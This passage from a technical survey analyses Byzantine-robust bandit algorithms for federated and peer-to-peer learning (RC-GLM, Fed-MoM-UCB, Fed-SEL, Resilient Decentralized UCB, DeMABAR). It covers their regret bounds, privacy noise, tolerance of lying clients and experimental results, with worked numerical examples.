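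Jadbabaie and colleagues left open whether T^(3/4) is necessary. Their lower bound for the group is only of order d√(MT), or d√(T/M) per agent. Their per-agent upper bounds also do not improve as agents are added. Even with α = 0, the median-of-means version has regret of order √T per agent.

### Clicks and other nonlinear rewards

A linear model can predict click probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by converting the score z = ⟨θ*, a⟩ of an arm with features a into a probability, g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1 gives 0.73. A generalized linear bandit likewise uses a smooth increasing function g to convert scores into mean rewards.

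For such rewards, agents would have to solve a nonlinear equation to estimate θ*, and their estimates would no longer be normally distributed around the true value. Mitra and colleagues' algorithm for this case, RC-GLM, therefore has the server combine the reports before solving anything. It uses a fixed set of arms, and each phase works as follows:

1. The server chooses how often each agent should pull each arm, using the same kind of design as RCLB.
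2. Each agent multiplies every reward by the feature vector of the arm that produced it, and sends the server the sum.
3. The server rescales these vectors so that the noise in an honest report has variance 1 in every direction. It then combines them with the iteratively reweighted mean.
4. It finds the θ that would produce the combined vector if every reward equalled its mean.
5. It uses this θ to predict each arm's reward, and drops arms that are more than two confidence widths below the best.

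The regret is of order (k₂/k₁)(α√log(1/α) + √(d/M))√(dT), where k₁ is the smallest slope of g over the possible scores, capped at 1, and k₂ is an upper bound on the slope that must be at least 1. For logistic rewards, the ratio k₂/k₁ is about 5 when scores lie between −1 and 1. It would be about 150 for scores between −5 and 5, because g is nearly flat at the ends, where very different scores give almost the same click rate.

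RC-GLM tolerates a smaller share of liars than RCLB because of the reweighted mean, which comes from Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*. Their analysis depends on each round of reweighting reducing the error left by the previous one. The ratio between successive errors, apart from a noise term, is at most

√(α(1 − α))/(1 − 2α).

This is 0.38 at α = 0.1, 0.67 at α = 0.2 and 0.97 at α = 0.27. It reaches 1 when 5α² − 5α + 1 = 0, which gives the earlier limit of α = (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28. Above that limit, the proof no longer shows that the rounds improve the estimate. The limit is specific to this estimator and its analysis. Dalalyan and Minasyan mention other estimators with nearly optimal error that tolerate α up to 1/3, and possibly up to 1/2.

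The collaborative term is √(d/M) instead of 1/√M because the guarantee covers the error in every direction, while an arm's prediction depends on the error in only one. The same is true when a server uses this estimator for linear rewards. Bounding the error in that one direction would be harder here than in the linear case, because the direction depends on the estimate of θ* itself. Mitra and colleagues left open whether the extra factor of √d can be removed. With it, the bound shows a benefit from collaboration only if there are considerably more agents than features. The theorem also requires more than log(160K²T²/δ) agents, where δ is the overall failure probability. For 50 arms, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, that means at least 41 agents.

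Clicks do not quite fit the theorem's assumption of normal noise with a known variance of 1, because a click is either 0 or 1 and its variance depends on the unknown θ*. If the covariance of the honest reports can be any unknown matrix, the α√log(1/α) term in Dalalyan and Minasyan's error bound becomes √α, which is nearly five times as large at α = 0.01.

The equation in step 4 may also have no solution. Mitra and colleagues' argument shows that it has at most one, but normal noise can push the combined average reward above 1, which no click probability can match. The server could then use the permitted θ that comes closest to solving the equation.

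### Adding differential privacy

Federated agents keep their raw data, but the messages they send can reveal information about their users. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from an algorithm's output. If one record changes, the probability of any set of outputs can rise to at most e^μ times what it was, plus a small ν, so a smaller μ gives more privacy.

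Jadbabaie and colleagues define a record as one message from one agent, covering a whole episode. They protect messages instead of individual rewards because an attacked agent might put any private information in a message. The server adds the noise because an attacker could remove noise that an agent had added, so users must trust the server.

The server uses the agents' running totals after every episode, so a single message affects all later outputs. If the server added separate noise to each message, a total over 1,000 episodes would contain 1,000 noise terms. The tree-based mechanism avoids this by adding noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... episodes. For example, the total after seven episodes combines the noisy sums for episodes 1–4, 5–6 and 7. With 1,000 episodes, each message contributes to at most ten blocks and each total combines at most nine blocks, so the noise in a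 total grows slowly with the number of episodes.

The noise must also be proportional to L, the number of rounds in an episode, because one message can change the totals by that much. The server therefore replaces messages that are too large with zeros. Communicating less often requires more noise, which makes it harder to reduce communication further.

Privacy raises the regret bound per agent from order dT^(3/4) to order d^(3/2)T^(3/4)√(log(2/ν)/μ). The exponent of T stays the same because the added noise is of order √T, and λ was already of that order. With 25 features, the extra √d multiplies the bound by 5. Halving μ raises it by about 40%.

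But the constants are very large. With 100 agents, five features, 10,000 rounds, μ = 1, ν = 10⁻⁶ and a 1% chance of failure, the proof allows for noise of up to about 430,000L in each total, while the honest totals can't exceed 10,000. Typical noise would be well below this limit, but the guarantee is of little use to a designer for runs of this length.

Noise added for privacy also makes lies harder to detect. Jadbabaie and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from their error bound, which multiplies the privacy noise by C_α. If honest agents' averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the server adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 to each, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.13. If a fifth of a large group lies, the liars can then shift the median by 0.042, compared with 0.016 without the noise. Adding more agents averages out the noise but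 does not remove this larger shift.

Since the server sees the original messages, it could combine them first and add noise only to the result. It would then need to bound how far any one message could move the geometric median, and that distance could be large when the messages are widely spread.

Without a trusted server, agents have to add the noise themselves, which is called local privacy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy*, study privacy with and without a trusted server, but without Byzantine agents. Their definition of privacy protects everything a user contributes, not just one message. They prove that local privacy multiplies regret by at least min{1/ε, M} or min{1/√ε, √M}, depending on the conditions, where ε plays the role of μ. For M = 100 agents and ε = 0.1, these factors are 10 and about 3. When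 all agents are honest, sharing reduces regret per agent by a factor of √M, which is 10 here, so local privacy can cancel most or all of that benefit.

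## When honest clients see different rewards

In the algorithms so far, honest agents would agree on an arm's mean reward if they all pulled it often enough, but in many federated systems they would not. Shi and Shen (2021), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a base station used to find the radio channel that is free most often across its coverage area. It cannot measure this from one spot, so it relies on devices spread over the area, and the share of time a channel is free differs somewhat from device to device. The server's goal is to find the arm with the highest mean over the whole population of clients, which may not be the best arm for a particular client.

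### Why an unusual report may be true

Suppose channel A is free 60% of the time on average, and the share at each device's location is normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of σ_c = 0.1. A single check returns 1 (free) or 0 (busy), with a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. After 10,000 checks, an honest device can estimate its own share with a standard error of about 0.005. If every device had the same share, a report of 0.50 would be 20 standard errors from the true value, and the server could safely ignore it. But because shares vary by location, about one honest device in six has a share of 0.50 or lower.

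Honest reports have a standard deviation of √(σ_c² + σ²/n) after n pulls, and extra pulls reduce only the second part. If a fifth of a large group lies, they can shift the median by 0.32 of these standard deviations:

| Pulls per client | Shift if all clients have the same mean | Shift if σ_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016 | 0.032 |

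If channel B is free 55% of the time on average and varies as much as A, the liars can lower A's median to 0.568 and raise B's to 0.582. The server then prefers B, no matter how long the devices keep checking. Another aggregation rule could do somewhat better. But the earlier two-world argument still applies, with the clients' own means in place of their noisy averages, so liars making up a fifth of the group can hide a gap of 0.32σ_c from any rule indefinitely.

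The attacker's choice of clients also starts to matter. Suppose it hijacks the 20% of devices where channel A is most often free and makes them report very low values. The median then falls to the 30th percentile of the original population, 0.52σ_c below the mean. The proofs in this area treat the honest clients as a random sample, so they do not cover an attacker who chooses clients this way.

Differences among honest clients can also be lopsided. Suppose 70% of diners would rate restaurant A at 0.9 and the other 30% at 0.1, while everybody rates restaurant B at 0.7. The population mean for A is 0.66, so B is better, but the median for A is 0.9. Averaging within groups before taking the median helps. With many random groups of three, the median of A's group averages is 0.63, which ranks B first.

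### How Fed-MoM-UCB works

Demirel and colleagues designed Fed-MoM-UCB for this problem, using the median of means (the median of group averages). The server knows σ, σ_c and a limit on the Byzantine fraction α. It also chooses a tolerance ε, which determines when the search stops. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The server recruits all M clients at the start.
2. In phase p, each client pulls every surviving arm until it has pulled that arm s(p) times in total. The server fixes this schedule in advance, for example as 10p or 2^p.
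3. Each client sends its average reward for each surviving arm.
4. For each arm, the server takes the median of means over G random groups of B clients.
5. It drops every arm whose median is at least two confidence widths below the highest.
6. It stops when one arm is left or when the width is small enough. The clients then pull the surviving arms equally often until round T.

The confidence width after n pulls per client is

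E = 2(σ/√n + σ_c)√((4η − 1) log 2/((2η − 1)B)),

where η = 1 − αM/G is the smallest share of groups that can be free of Byzantine clients. The σ/√n term shrinks as clients pull more, but the σ_c term does not. Larger groups would reduce it, but the Byzantine fraction limits how large they can be.

In one of Demirel and colleagues' experiments, with α = 0.2, σ = 0.5, σ_c = 0.01 and groups of one, the width is 0.21 after 100 pulls and 0.05 after 10,000. It can never fall below 0.035. Dropping a bad arm for certain requires a gap of four widths, so the limit on what the server is sure to detect is

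ω = 8σ_c√((4η − 1) log 2/((2η − 1)B)),

which is 0.139 in this experiment. Demirel and colleagues call ω the unavoidable error margin.

Shi and Shen's own algorithm, Fed2-UCB, assumes honest clients and takes plain averages. It recruits new clients in every phase to average out the differences between them. There is no reason to do this in Fed-MoM-UCB, because later recruits would not narrow its width.

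Each communication round adds a fixed amount C per client to the regret. With ε = 0.05, the experiment's formula gives up to about 19,200 pulls of each surviving arm. That takes at most 1,923 rounds of communication if s(p) = 10p but only 15 if s(p) = 2^p. With 89 clients and C = 1, communication adds at most about 171,000 to the regret in the first case and 1,335 in the second. The clients could report just once, after 19,200 pulls of every arm, but they would then pull the worst arms as often as the best.

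### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee uses an unusual definition of regret. Let β = ω + ε. Pulling an arm with a gap Δ above β counts as a loss of Δ − β, and pulling any other arm counts as no loss at all. The 2022 preprint proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the group's total regret on this measure is of order

log(KT/δ) × (the sum of 1/(Δ − ω) over arms with Δ > β, plus C times the number of communication rounds),

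apart from a term for rounding up the length of phases. The constants depend on α, σ and the group size. The preprint's abstract allows at most half of the clients to be Byzantine, but the theorem requires α to be strictly below one half.

The log T factor comes entirely from the number of clients. The number of times each client pulls a bad arm before stopping does not depend on T, but the server recruits on the order of log(KT/δ) clients to make its estimates reliable in every phase.

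Demirel and colleagues published a revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, with Artun Saday as the new first author. According to its abstract, if fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, regret with respect to β-optimal arms (those with a gap of at most β) stays bounded over time with high probability, which is stronger than order log T. The abstract also calls the margin a "discernibility margin" rather than an unavoidable one. The preprint's argument already makes a bounded result plausible. It sets the number of clients to allow for as many as T phases, but the algorithm stops after a number of phases that depends on ε and the schedule, so counting only those phases would remove T from the bound.

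Neither version is guaranteed to find the best arm when the second-best arm is within the margin. Suppose two channels are free 95% and 90% of the time, with the other settings as in the experiment. The server drops an arm only if the medians differ by two widths, which is never less than 0.069. The gap here is 0.05, so the server will almost certainly keep both channels, and each client will divide its pulls equally between them. Over 50,000 rounds, each client's ordinary regret is about 1,250, while the regret in the theorem is zero. If the gap is between 0.069 and 0.139, whether the server separates the two channels depends partly on the Byzantine clients' lies.

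A client could do better by choosing between the surviving arms on its own. With the earlier allowance of two standard errors, it would need about 6,400 pulls of each channel and incur a regret of 320. Each client could also settle on the channel that is best at its own location. In this example, nearly every client would choose the same one, because the clients' own gaps vary by only about 0.014.

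The margin is also much larger than the differences that cause it, at nearly 14 times σ_c here. With σ_c = 0.1, as in the earlier channel example, ω would be 1.39. No two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by that much, so the guarantee would be uninformative. Getting the margin below 0.1 with a fifth of clients Byzantine requires σ_c below about 0.007.

Some margin is unavoidable, but the two-world argument only proves that it must be at least 0.32σ_c, or 0.0032 in the experiment. The server's margin is larger partly because the proof covers lopsided client populations as well as normal ones, and partly because its constants are loose. If only 1% of clients were Byzantine (α = 0.01), the server could use groups of 31 and reduce the margin to about 2.6σ_c, but the formula would then require roughly 2,100 clients.

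### What the experiments found

Demirel and colleagues' preprint compares Fed-MoM-UCB with Fed2-UCB on ten arms with mean rewards from 0.4 to 0.95. The four highest means are 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

In the first experiment, T was 50,000 and a fifth of the clients were Byzantine. The Byzantine clients reported values between 0 and 0.1 for the three best arms and between 0.9 and 1 for the rest. Fed-MoM-UCB recruited 89 clients and dropped the seven worse arms, so its regret stopped growing. Fed2-UCB's regret grew linearly, and recruiting more clients only increased it. Fed2-UCB recruited an average of 1,237 clients when it added ten per phase, and 16,710 when the number added doubled each phase.

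The second experiment used a milder attack, in which the Byzantine clients reported honestly on the seven worse arms. With α = 0.2, Fed2-UCB had lower regret than Fed-MoM-UCB, partly because Fed-MoM-UCB communicated for longer. With α = 0.25, Fed2-UCB dropped all three of the best arms. The averages explain the change. If these clients report about 0.05 for the best arm, its average is 0.77 at α = 0.2, which is still above the fourth-best arm's 0.75, but it falls to 0.725 at α = 0.25. The order reverses at about α = 0.22, so a test at α = 0.2 alone would not have revealed the failure.

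The third experiment varied the group size, with α = 0.1. The three designs had similar margins, about 0.1, but needed different numbers of clients: 123 in pairs, 193 in pairs, and 362 in groups of four. Regret was lowest with 123 clients and highest with 362, but the measure adds up regret over all clients, which puts designs with more clients at a disadvantage.

These experiments test resistance to crude attacks more than the handling of differences between clients. The clients' means had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a single reward. The attacks also pushed the three best arms down together, which leaves their order intact. A more damaging attack would target the order of the best two.

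The regret measure also makes the contrast between the algorithms look sharper. In the first experiment β was 0.189, so the measure counted an arm with a gap of 0.15 as optimal. By a similar calculation, plain averaging would have favoured the fourth-best arm, whose gap of 0.20 is just above β.

### Clients that can try only some arms

Clients can also differ in which arms they can pull. *Exploiting Heterogeneity in Robust Federated Best-Arm Identification* (Mitra, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) describes a team of robots searching for a chemical leak. Each robot can read only the sensors in its own part of the area. Each sensor is an arm, and the best arm is the one with the highest average reading. The goal is to identify that arm with probability at least 1 − δ using few pulls and messages, not to minimize regret.

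The Fed-SEL algorithm has two phases. In the first, each client pulls each of its surviving arms once per step and sends nothing. After t steps, it drops any arm whose average reward is at least c√(log(4NKt²/δ)/t) below the client's highest average. Here N is the number of clients, K is the number of arms this client can try, and c is a constant. When only one arm is left, the client is ready to report. In the second phase, the clients periodically exchange messages with the server to find the best of these remaining arms.

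Differences between clients can make this task easier. Suppose one client has arms with means of 0.90 and 0.85, and another has arms with means of 0.50 and 0.45. With c = 2 and δ = 0.05, each client needs about 43,000 pulls per arm to find its own best arm. By then its estimate is accurate to within 0.025, so the clients need only one exchange of messages to tell that 0.90 is higher than 0.50. If the means were instead 0.90 and 0.20 for one client and 0.88 and 0.10 for the other, each would find its own best arm quickly, but they would need many more pulls to compare 0.90 with 0.88.

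Karpov and Zhang (2022), in *Parallel Best Arm Identification in Heterogeneous Environments*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different kind of heterogeneity. Their agents may face different environments and want the best arm for the combined environment. They prove that the trade-off between time and communication rounds is inherently worse in this setting than when all agents face the same environment. In Fed-SEL, by contrast, each arm belongs to one client and has one mean, so the server never has to average conflicting observations of it.

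### Enough clients for every arm

If only one robot can reach the leak and that robot is Byzantine, the server has no reliable way to find the leak, because the robot can send exactly what an honest robot in a clean area would send. Mitra, Pappas and Hassani therefore use redundancy in their robust versions of Fed-SEL, so that the server does not depend on a single client for any set of arms. The argument for the one-half limit applies to each set separately, so if up to f of the clients that can sample a set may be Byzantine, the set needs at least 2f + 1 clients.

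A majority vote is useful only if the honest clients agree, so they should not report before they have explored enough. Suppose three clients share the same two arms, with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and one client is Byzantine and always votes for the worse arm. After ten pulls of each arm, an honest client picks the wrong one about a third of the time. Either honest client's error makes the majority wrong, so the vote fails about 54% of the time. If the honest clients wait until each has only a 1% chance of error, the vote fails about 2% of the time. Fed-SEL's silent first phase provides this delay.

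The delay also makes clients that never report harder to handle. The length of the first phase depends on gaps that nobody knows in advance, so the server cannot distinguish a slow honest client from a silent Byzantine one. To avoid waiting forever, the server has to proceed once all but f of a set's clients have reported. The f missing clients may all be honest, and f of the reports received may be false. Honest reports are therefore guaranteed to outnumber false ones only if the set has at least 3f + 1 clients. For f = 1, that means four clients per set, or three if honest clients always finish by a known deadline.

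A low Byzantine fraction overall does not ensure that every set has an honest majority. With 20 sets of three clients, an attacker needs to control only two of the 60 clients, if both can reach the set that contains the best arm. Random failures can also produce a Byzantine majority. If each client is independently Byzantine with probability 0.1, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 20 sets has one. The chance falls to 16% with five clients per set and 5% with seven.

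Demirel and colleagues point out that Fed-SEL assumes all clients who can try an arm see the same mean. Fed-MoM-UCB assumes that every client can try every arm. Restaurant reviews satisfy neither assumption. Suppose three people have reviewed a restaurant, one of them is lying, and honest diners' own mean ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1. The two honest diners' means differ by 0.11 on average, and the liar can move the median to either one. Repeat visits by the same diners would not reduce this difference.

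## Peer networks that share reward estimates

Without a server, each agent has to filter its neighbours' messages itself, so every honest agent needs a majority of honest neighbours. Suppose 1,000 robots each have ten neighbours, and 100 of the robots, chosen at random, are Byzantine. The average honest robot has one Byzantine neighbour, but about 12 of the 900 honest robots have four or more. If the designer allows for up to three Byzantine neighbours per robot, those 12 have no guarantee. Allowing for four, the most that still leaves an honest majority among ten neighbours, would leave one or two robots without a guarantee.

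### What liars can do without a server

A Byzantine peer can send a different false reward estimate to each neighbour. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Jingxuan Zhu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), simulates an attacker that knows which reports each neighbour will compare. The attacker copies the second-lowest of those reports for the best arm and the second-highest for every other arm. A neighbour that discards only the lowest and highest reports for each arm therefore keeps the false estimates.

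Relaying reports lets honest agents learn from distant parts of the network, but a Byzantine agent can also alter the reports it relays. If one Byzantine robot is the only link between two halves of a fleet, it can rewrite every report that crosses, and a robot on the other side would receive reports that seem to come from 500 robots but were all written by one. For this reason, Hu and colleagues let agents relay reports when the adversary has a corruption budget, but let them communicate only with their immediate neighbours when some agents may be Byzantine.

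Many peer algorithms designed for honest agents use running consensus, in which each agent repeatedly averages its own estimate with its neighbours' estimates. Adding a trimmed mean does not make this safe against Byzantine agents. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four agents that all communicate with one another and an arm that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. One agent is Byzantine and always reports 1/3. Each honest agent discards the highest and lowest of the three reports it receives and averages the remaining one with its own estimate. After one step, the honest agents' expected estimate has fallen from 1/2 to 11/24, and according to the paper's analysis it never recovers.

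The error persists because a false value that trimming misses enters the next estimate an honest agent sends. In simulations with ten fully connected agents, one of them Byzantine, two consensus algorithms with added trimming had regret that appeared to grow linearly. It is safer for agents to send only the averages of rewards they observed themselves, because other agents' false reports cannot change those averages.

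### Early models of false reports

Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, assumed that a Byzantine agent reports its true reward with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sends a random number drawn from a fixed, unknown distribution. Other agents pass the message on unaltered. Each agent splits the rewards it has received for an arm into two halves, uses one half to find the range where most rewards lie, and averages the rewards in the other half that fall within that range. It then follows the UCB rule with an extra σ√ε in the confidence width, where σ is the standard deviation of a reward.

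If messages can cross the whole network, the leading term of the group's regret is no larger than for a single agent. But the extra width does not shrink with more data. The regret bound has (Δ − 2σ√ε)² in its denominator, so it is meaningful only for gaps above 2σ√ε. With σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, ε must be below 1%. The theorem states a weaker condition, ε < Δ/(2σ), which would allow values up to 10% and appears to be a mistake. In the experiment, 200 agents had much lower regret than they would have had alone, but only one report in a thousand was false. The algorithm also trims an agent's own rewards along with everyone else's.

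An adversary that chooses which false rewards to report is harder to resist. *One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary change any reported reward by up to ε, and its algorithm does not need to know ε. However, its bound on group regret contains a term of order MTKγε, where M is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, K the number of arms and γ the number of steps a message can travel. With ten arms, γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this term is 1,000 per agent, ignoring constants. An agent that ignored all messages would have regret of order log T, so in a long enough run the guarantee is worse than the one for learning alone. The guarantee does not help against a Byzantine agent that can report 0 instead of 1, because ε is then 1.

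### Trimming at every agent

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, Resilient Decentralized UCB, tolerates arbitrary lies, including different lies to different neighbours. Each agent knows a limit f on the number of its Byzantine neighbours. It starts by pulling every arm once. In each later round, it does the following:

1. It sends its neighbours two numbers for each arm: how often it has pulled the arm and its average reward.
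2. For each arm, it ignores any neighbour that has pulled the arm much less often than it has. A neighbour passes this check if its claimed count, multiplied by a constant κ between 1 and 2, is at least the agent's own count.
3. If more than 2f neighbours pass, the agent discards the f highest and f lowest of their averages. It then averages the remaining reports with its own. If 2f or fewer pass, it uses only its own average.
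4. It adds an exploration bonus of √(2g log t/n), where t is the current round and n is its own number of pulls of the arm. The factor g is 1 if the agent is relying on its own average. If it has kept b neighbours' reports, g is κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)².
5. It pulls the arm with the highest total.

Suppose f = 2, κ = 1.5, and an agent with seven neighbours has pulled an arm 100 times, with an average of 0.58. Its five honest neighbours have pulled the arm 150, 120, 90, 70 and 40 times, with averages of 0.60, 0.61, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.70. The two Byzantine neighbours each claim 1,000 pulls and an average of 0.10. The agent ignores the neighbour with 40 pulls because it only uses reports based on at least 67. It then discards the two lowest averages, which are the false reports, and the two highest, 0.61 and 0.64. It averages the remaining 0.57 and 0.60 with its own 0.58 to get 0.583. With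 b = 2, g is 0.61, so the bonus is 78% of what it would be for an agent working alone.

False counts only help liars pass the check, because the agent gives equal weight to every report it keeps. If liars send different reports to different neighbours and steer them towards different arms, honest agents' counts may diverge, and agents will then ignore more of their honest neighbours. The trimming is still safe, because an agent uses its neighbours' reports only when more than 2f of them pass the check.

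### How many neighbours an agent needs

UCB1, the standard single-agent UCB algorithm, has a regret bound of about 8 log T/Δ for each suboptimal arm. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 737. The bound for Resilient Decentralized UCB multiplies this by g, roughly speaking, and depends on the number of neighbours as follows:

- With any number of neighbours, g is at most 1, so each honest agent's bound is no worse than UCB1's. The network does not even have to be connected.
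- With at least 2f + 1 neighbours, an agent can have reports left after trimming, provided enough neighbours pass the count check. Its bound can then be lower than UCB1's, but this is not guaranteed.
- If every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the total bound for all honest agents is strictly lower than if they all learned alone.

The last result requires f extra neighbours because of the count check. For any arm, the honest agent that has pulled it least has at least 2f + 1 honest neighbours, all of which pass the check, so at least one report remains after trimming. Therefore, at least one honest agent benefits in every round.

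This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a different agent may benefit in each round, and an agent's bound depends on the largest value of g log t in any round. The printed proof replaces a sum of these maxima with the maximum of a sum, which can be smaller. Without that step, the total bound is still strictly lower than for separate learners, but the proven saving may come from a single agent in the last round. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that saving would be only 0.008.

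Also, g never falls below κ/4, so even with thousands of neighbours the bound can be at best a quarter of UCB1's. This limit comes from the proof, which allows for one honest neighbour receiving about half the total weight.

Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound of order log T / (|N| − 2f + 1) for an agent with |N| neighbours, where the denominator is the number of reports the agent can use. The proof assumes that the agent discards 2f reports, so the bound applies only to algorithms that trim in this way.

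All these guarantees compare upper bounds, so an agent could still do better alone, as sometimes happened in the simulations. The simulations used four arms with means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The Byzantine agents reported 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which made the second arm look best, and copied their pull counts from honest agents. With five agents, one of them Byzantine, and each link present with probability 0.8, every honest agent had lower regret than it would have had alone, even though the 3f + 1 condition would have required every possible link. With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, the algorithm also did well on fixed networks, and more links helped. When the links changed at random in every round, however, it sometimes did worse than separate learners.

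In practice, cutting the bonus to about 35% of the size used in the proof considerably reduced regret, as a similar change does for UCB1. Zhu and colleagues could not prove a bound for the smaller bonus.

### Sharing the work in equal epochs

DeMABAR, by Hu and colleagues, is designed to provide a larger benefit and needs far fewer messages. It adapts a single-agent algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, which occasionally pulls bad arms instead of dropping them. In that algorithm, epoch length depends on the estimated gaps, so agents with different estimates would finish at different times. DeMABAR gives all agents the same epoch length, which depends only on quantities they know in advance.

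Here, an agent's neighbourhood includes the agent itself. Let v be the size of the smallest neighbourhood around an agent or any of its neighbours, and v_min the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the whole network. The constant λ is 512 log(2MT). Each agent starts by assuming that every arm has a gap of 1, and in epoch m it does the following:

1. It plans how often to pull each arm. The plan is 16λ/((1 − 2α)v) divided by the square of the arm's estimated gap, up to a maximum of 4^(m−1)λ/((1 − 2α)v).
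2. It gives the rest of the epoch to the arm that currently looks best. Every epoch lasts 4^(m−1)Kλ/((1 − 2α)v_min) rounds, rounded up, and in each round the agent picks an arm at random in the planned proportions.
3. It sends its neighbours its total reward and planned number of pulls for each arm.
4. For each arm, it ignores neighbours whose planned number of pulls is below what it needs. If too few reports remain, it lowers its requirement and readmits them all.
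5. It discards equally many of the highest and lowest averages, so that a fraction 1 − 2α of the neighbourhood remains, and takes the average of the rest.
6. It updates its estimated gaps, which it never sets below 2^−m.

Step 1 divides by (1 − 2α)v to spread the pulls over the reports that remain after trimming. If an agent needs 6,000 pulls of an arm, and its neighbourhood has ten members with α = 0.2, six reports will remain, so each member should make at least 1,000 pulls. The factor of 16 allows for honest agents whose estimates of the same gap differ by up to a factor of four.

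An agent trims fewer reports when the count check has already excluded some. In the neighbourhood of ten, an agent normally discards the two highest and two lowest reports, leaving six. If both liars claim too few pulls, the agent ignores their reports and discards only one from each end of the remaining eight, which also leaves six.

A bad arm soon gets a small share of the pulls. With four arms and equal neighbourhoods, an arm with an estimated gap of 1/2 gets a quarter of the pulls in the early epochs but only 1.6% in epoch 6. The few remaining pulls give the agent a chance to correct the estimate if it is wrong.

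Because epochs roughly quadruple in length, the agents send on the order of M log(MT) messages. For M = 100 agents and T = 1 million rounds, this is about 1,800, compared with 100 million if every agent sends a message in every round.

One poorly connected agent can slow the whole network. With 100 agents, ten arms, α = 0.2 and a million rounds, the first epoch lasts about 3,300 rounds if every neighbourhood has at least 50 members. If one agent has only two neighbours, v_min is 3, and the first epoch lasts about 54,000 rounds for every agent. During that epoch, well-connected agents mostly pull whichever arm they happen to treat as best, since they have no estimates yet.

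| | Resilient Decentralized UCB | DeMABAR |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent | One per round | One per epoch, of order log(MT) |
| What agents must know | f | α, M, T, v and v_min |
| Agent's own average | Always included | May be trimmed |
| Too few usable reports | The agent relies on its own data | The agent lowers its requirement |
| Largest benefit in the regret bound | A factor of four | In proportion to the neighbourhood size |

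### DeMABAR in simulations

Hu and colleagues tested DeMABAR over 50,000 rounds, with 50 runs of each experiment. The first experiments gave the adversary a fixed corruption budget. With ten fully connected agents and ten arms, the budget was 1,500 or 2,000 when the adversary could attack all the agents, and 6,000 or 8,000 when it could attack only three. With 20 arms, these budgets doubled. DeMABAR had the lowest regret in every case. Resilient Decentralized UCB had nearly linear regret when the adversary could corrupt every agent's rewards, an attack its guarantee does not cover.

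The Byzantine experiment used a small network with two Byzantine agents, in which each honest agent had at most one Byzantine neighbour. In one attack, the Byzantine agents reversed the rewards, for example reporting 0.1 for an arm with a mean of 0.9, and inflated their pull counts. In the other, they added a different random bias to each arm. DeMABAR had lower regret than Resilient Decentralized UCB under both attacks, but Tsallis-INF, which each agent ran without cooperating, did about as well as DeMABAR. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to show the benefit of cooperation. They expect a clear advantage in larger networks but did not test any.

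The rewards may also have made cooperation less useful. The paper describes them as normally distributed with means between 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01. An agent that knew the noise was this small could usually find the best of ten arms after pulling each of them once, so it would learn little from its neighbours. The description may be wrong, however, because the adversary in the budget experiments acts only when a reward equals 1, which would almost never happen with these rewards.

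The experiments also used a λ of 84, far below the roughly 7,070 that the proof requires for ten agents and 50,000 rounds. With ten arms, α = 1/3 and a fully connected network, the larger value would make the first epoch last about 21,000 rounds, during which agents would pull all arms equally often. The smaller value shortens it to about 250 rounds. The results therefore support the method only with a λ too small for the guarantee to apply.

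### Does the bound hold in large neighbourhoods?

DeMABAR's regret bound shrinks towards zero as neighbourhoods grow, which conflicts with the unavoidable regret of order α²/Δ. As discussed earlier, this conflict comes from how the proof treats trimming. The calculation below is an independent check and not a published result.

The proof first replaces each false report that survives trimming with a mixture of two trimmed honest reports. The estimate then becomes a weighted average of honest reports, with weights that depend on which reports the agent trimmed. This step is correct. Lemma 4, for corruption budgets, and Lemma 12, for Byzantine agents, then calculate the expected value of the estimate as if these weights were constants and apply the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to be from its mean.

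The weights depend on the reports. When all the dishonest neighbours misreport in the same direction, trimming shifts the estimate, and adding neighbours does not reduce the shift.

The lemma's formula can be used to find a network size at which the lemma fails. According to the proof, an agent's estimate of an arm's mean in the first epoch is almost certainly within 0.125 of the truth. Suppose 3,600 agents all hear one another, a fifth of them are Byzantine, T is 10,000, and there are two arms with rewards of 1 or 0 and means near 0.5. Each agent then pulls each arm about four times in the first epoch. If all 720 Byzantine agents report a very low value for one arm, trimming removes their reports and the highest 720 of the 2,880 honest ones. The remaining reports are on average 0.127 too low. An error larger than 0.125 is therefore more likely than not, although the lemma puts its probability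 at less than one in 10¹⁵.

Pulling the arms more often does not help, because the shift and the lemma's error bound both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With α = 0.4, the lemma fails at about 1,500 agents. In small neighbourhoods, the bound is much larger than the shift. For a neighbourhood of ten in a network of 100 agents, with α = 0.2, it is nearly 20 times the shift that two liars can cause.

The regret bound itself is harder to contradict because its constants are so large. The earlier estimate that the bound falls below α²/(2Δ) at about 7,000 neighbours left out constants. With the constants in the proof, the bound falls below that value only at roughly a billion neighbours. No real network will reach that size, but the claim that regret per agent keeps falling in proportion to the number of neighbours cannot be right.

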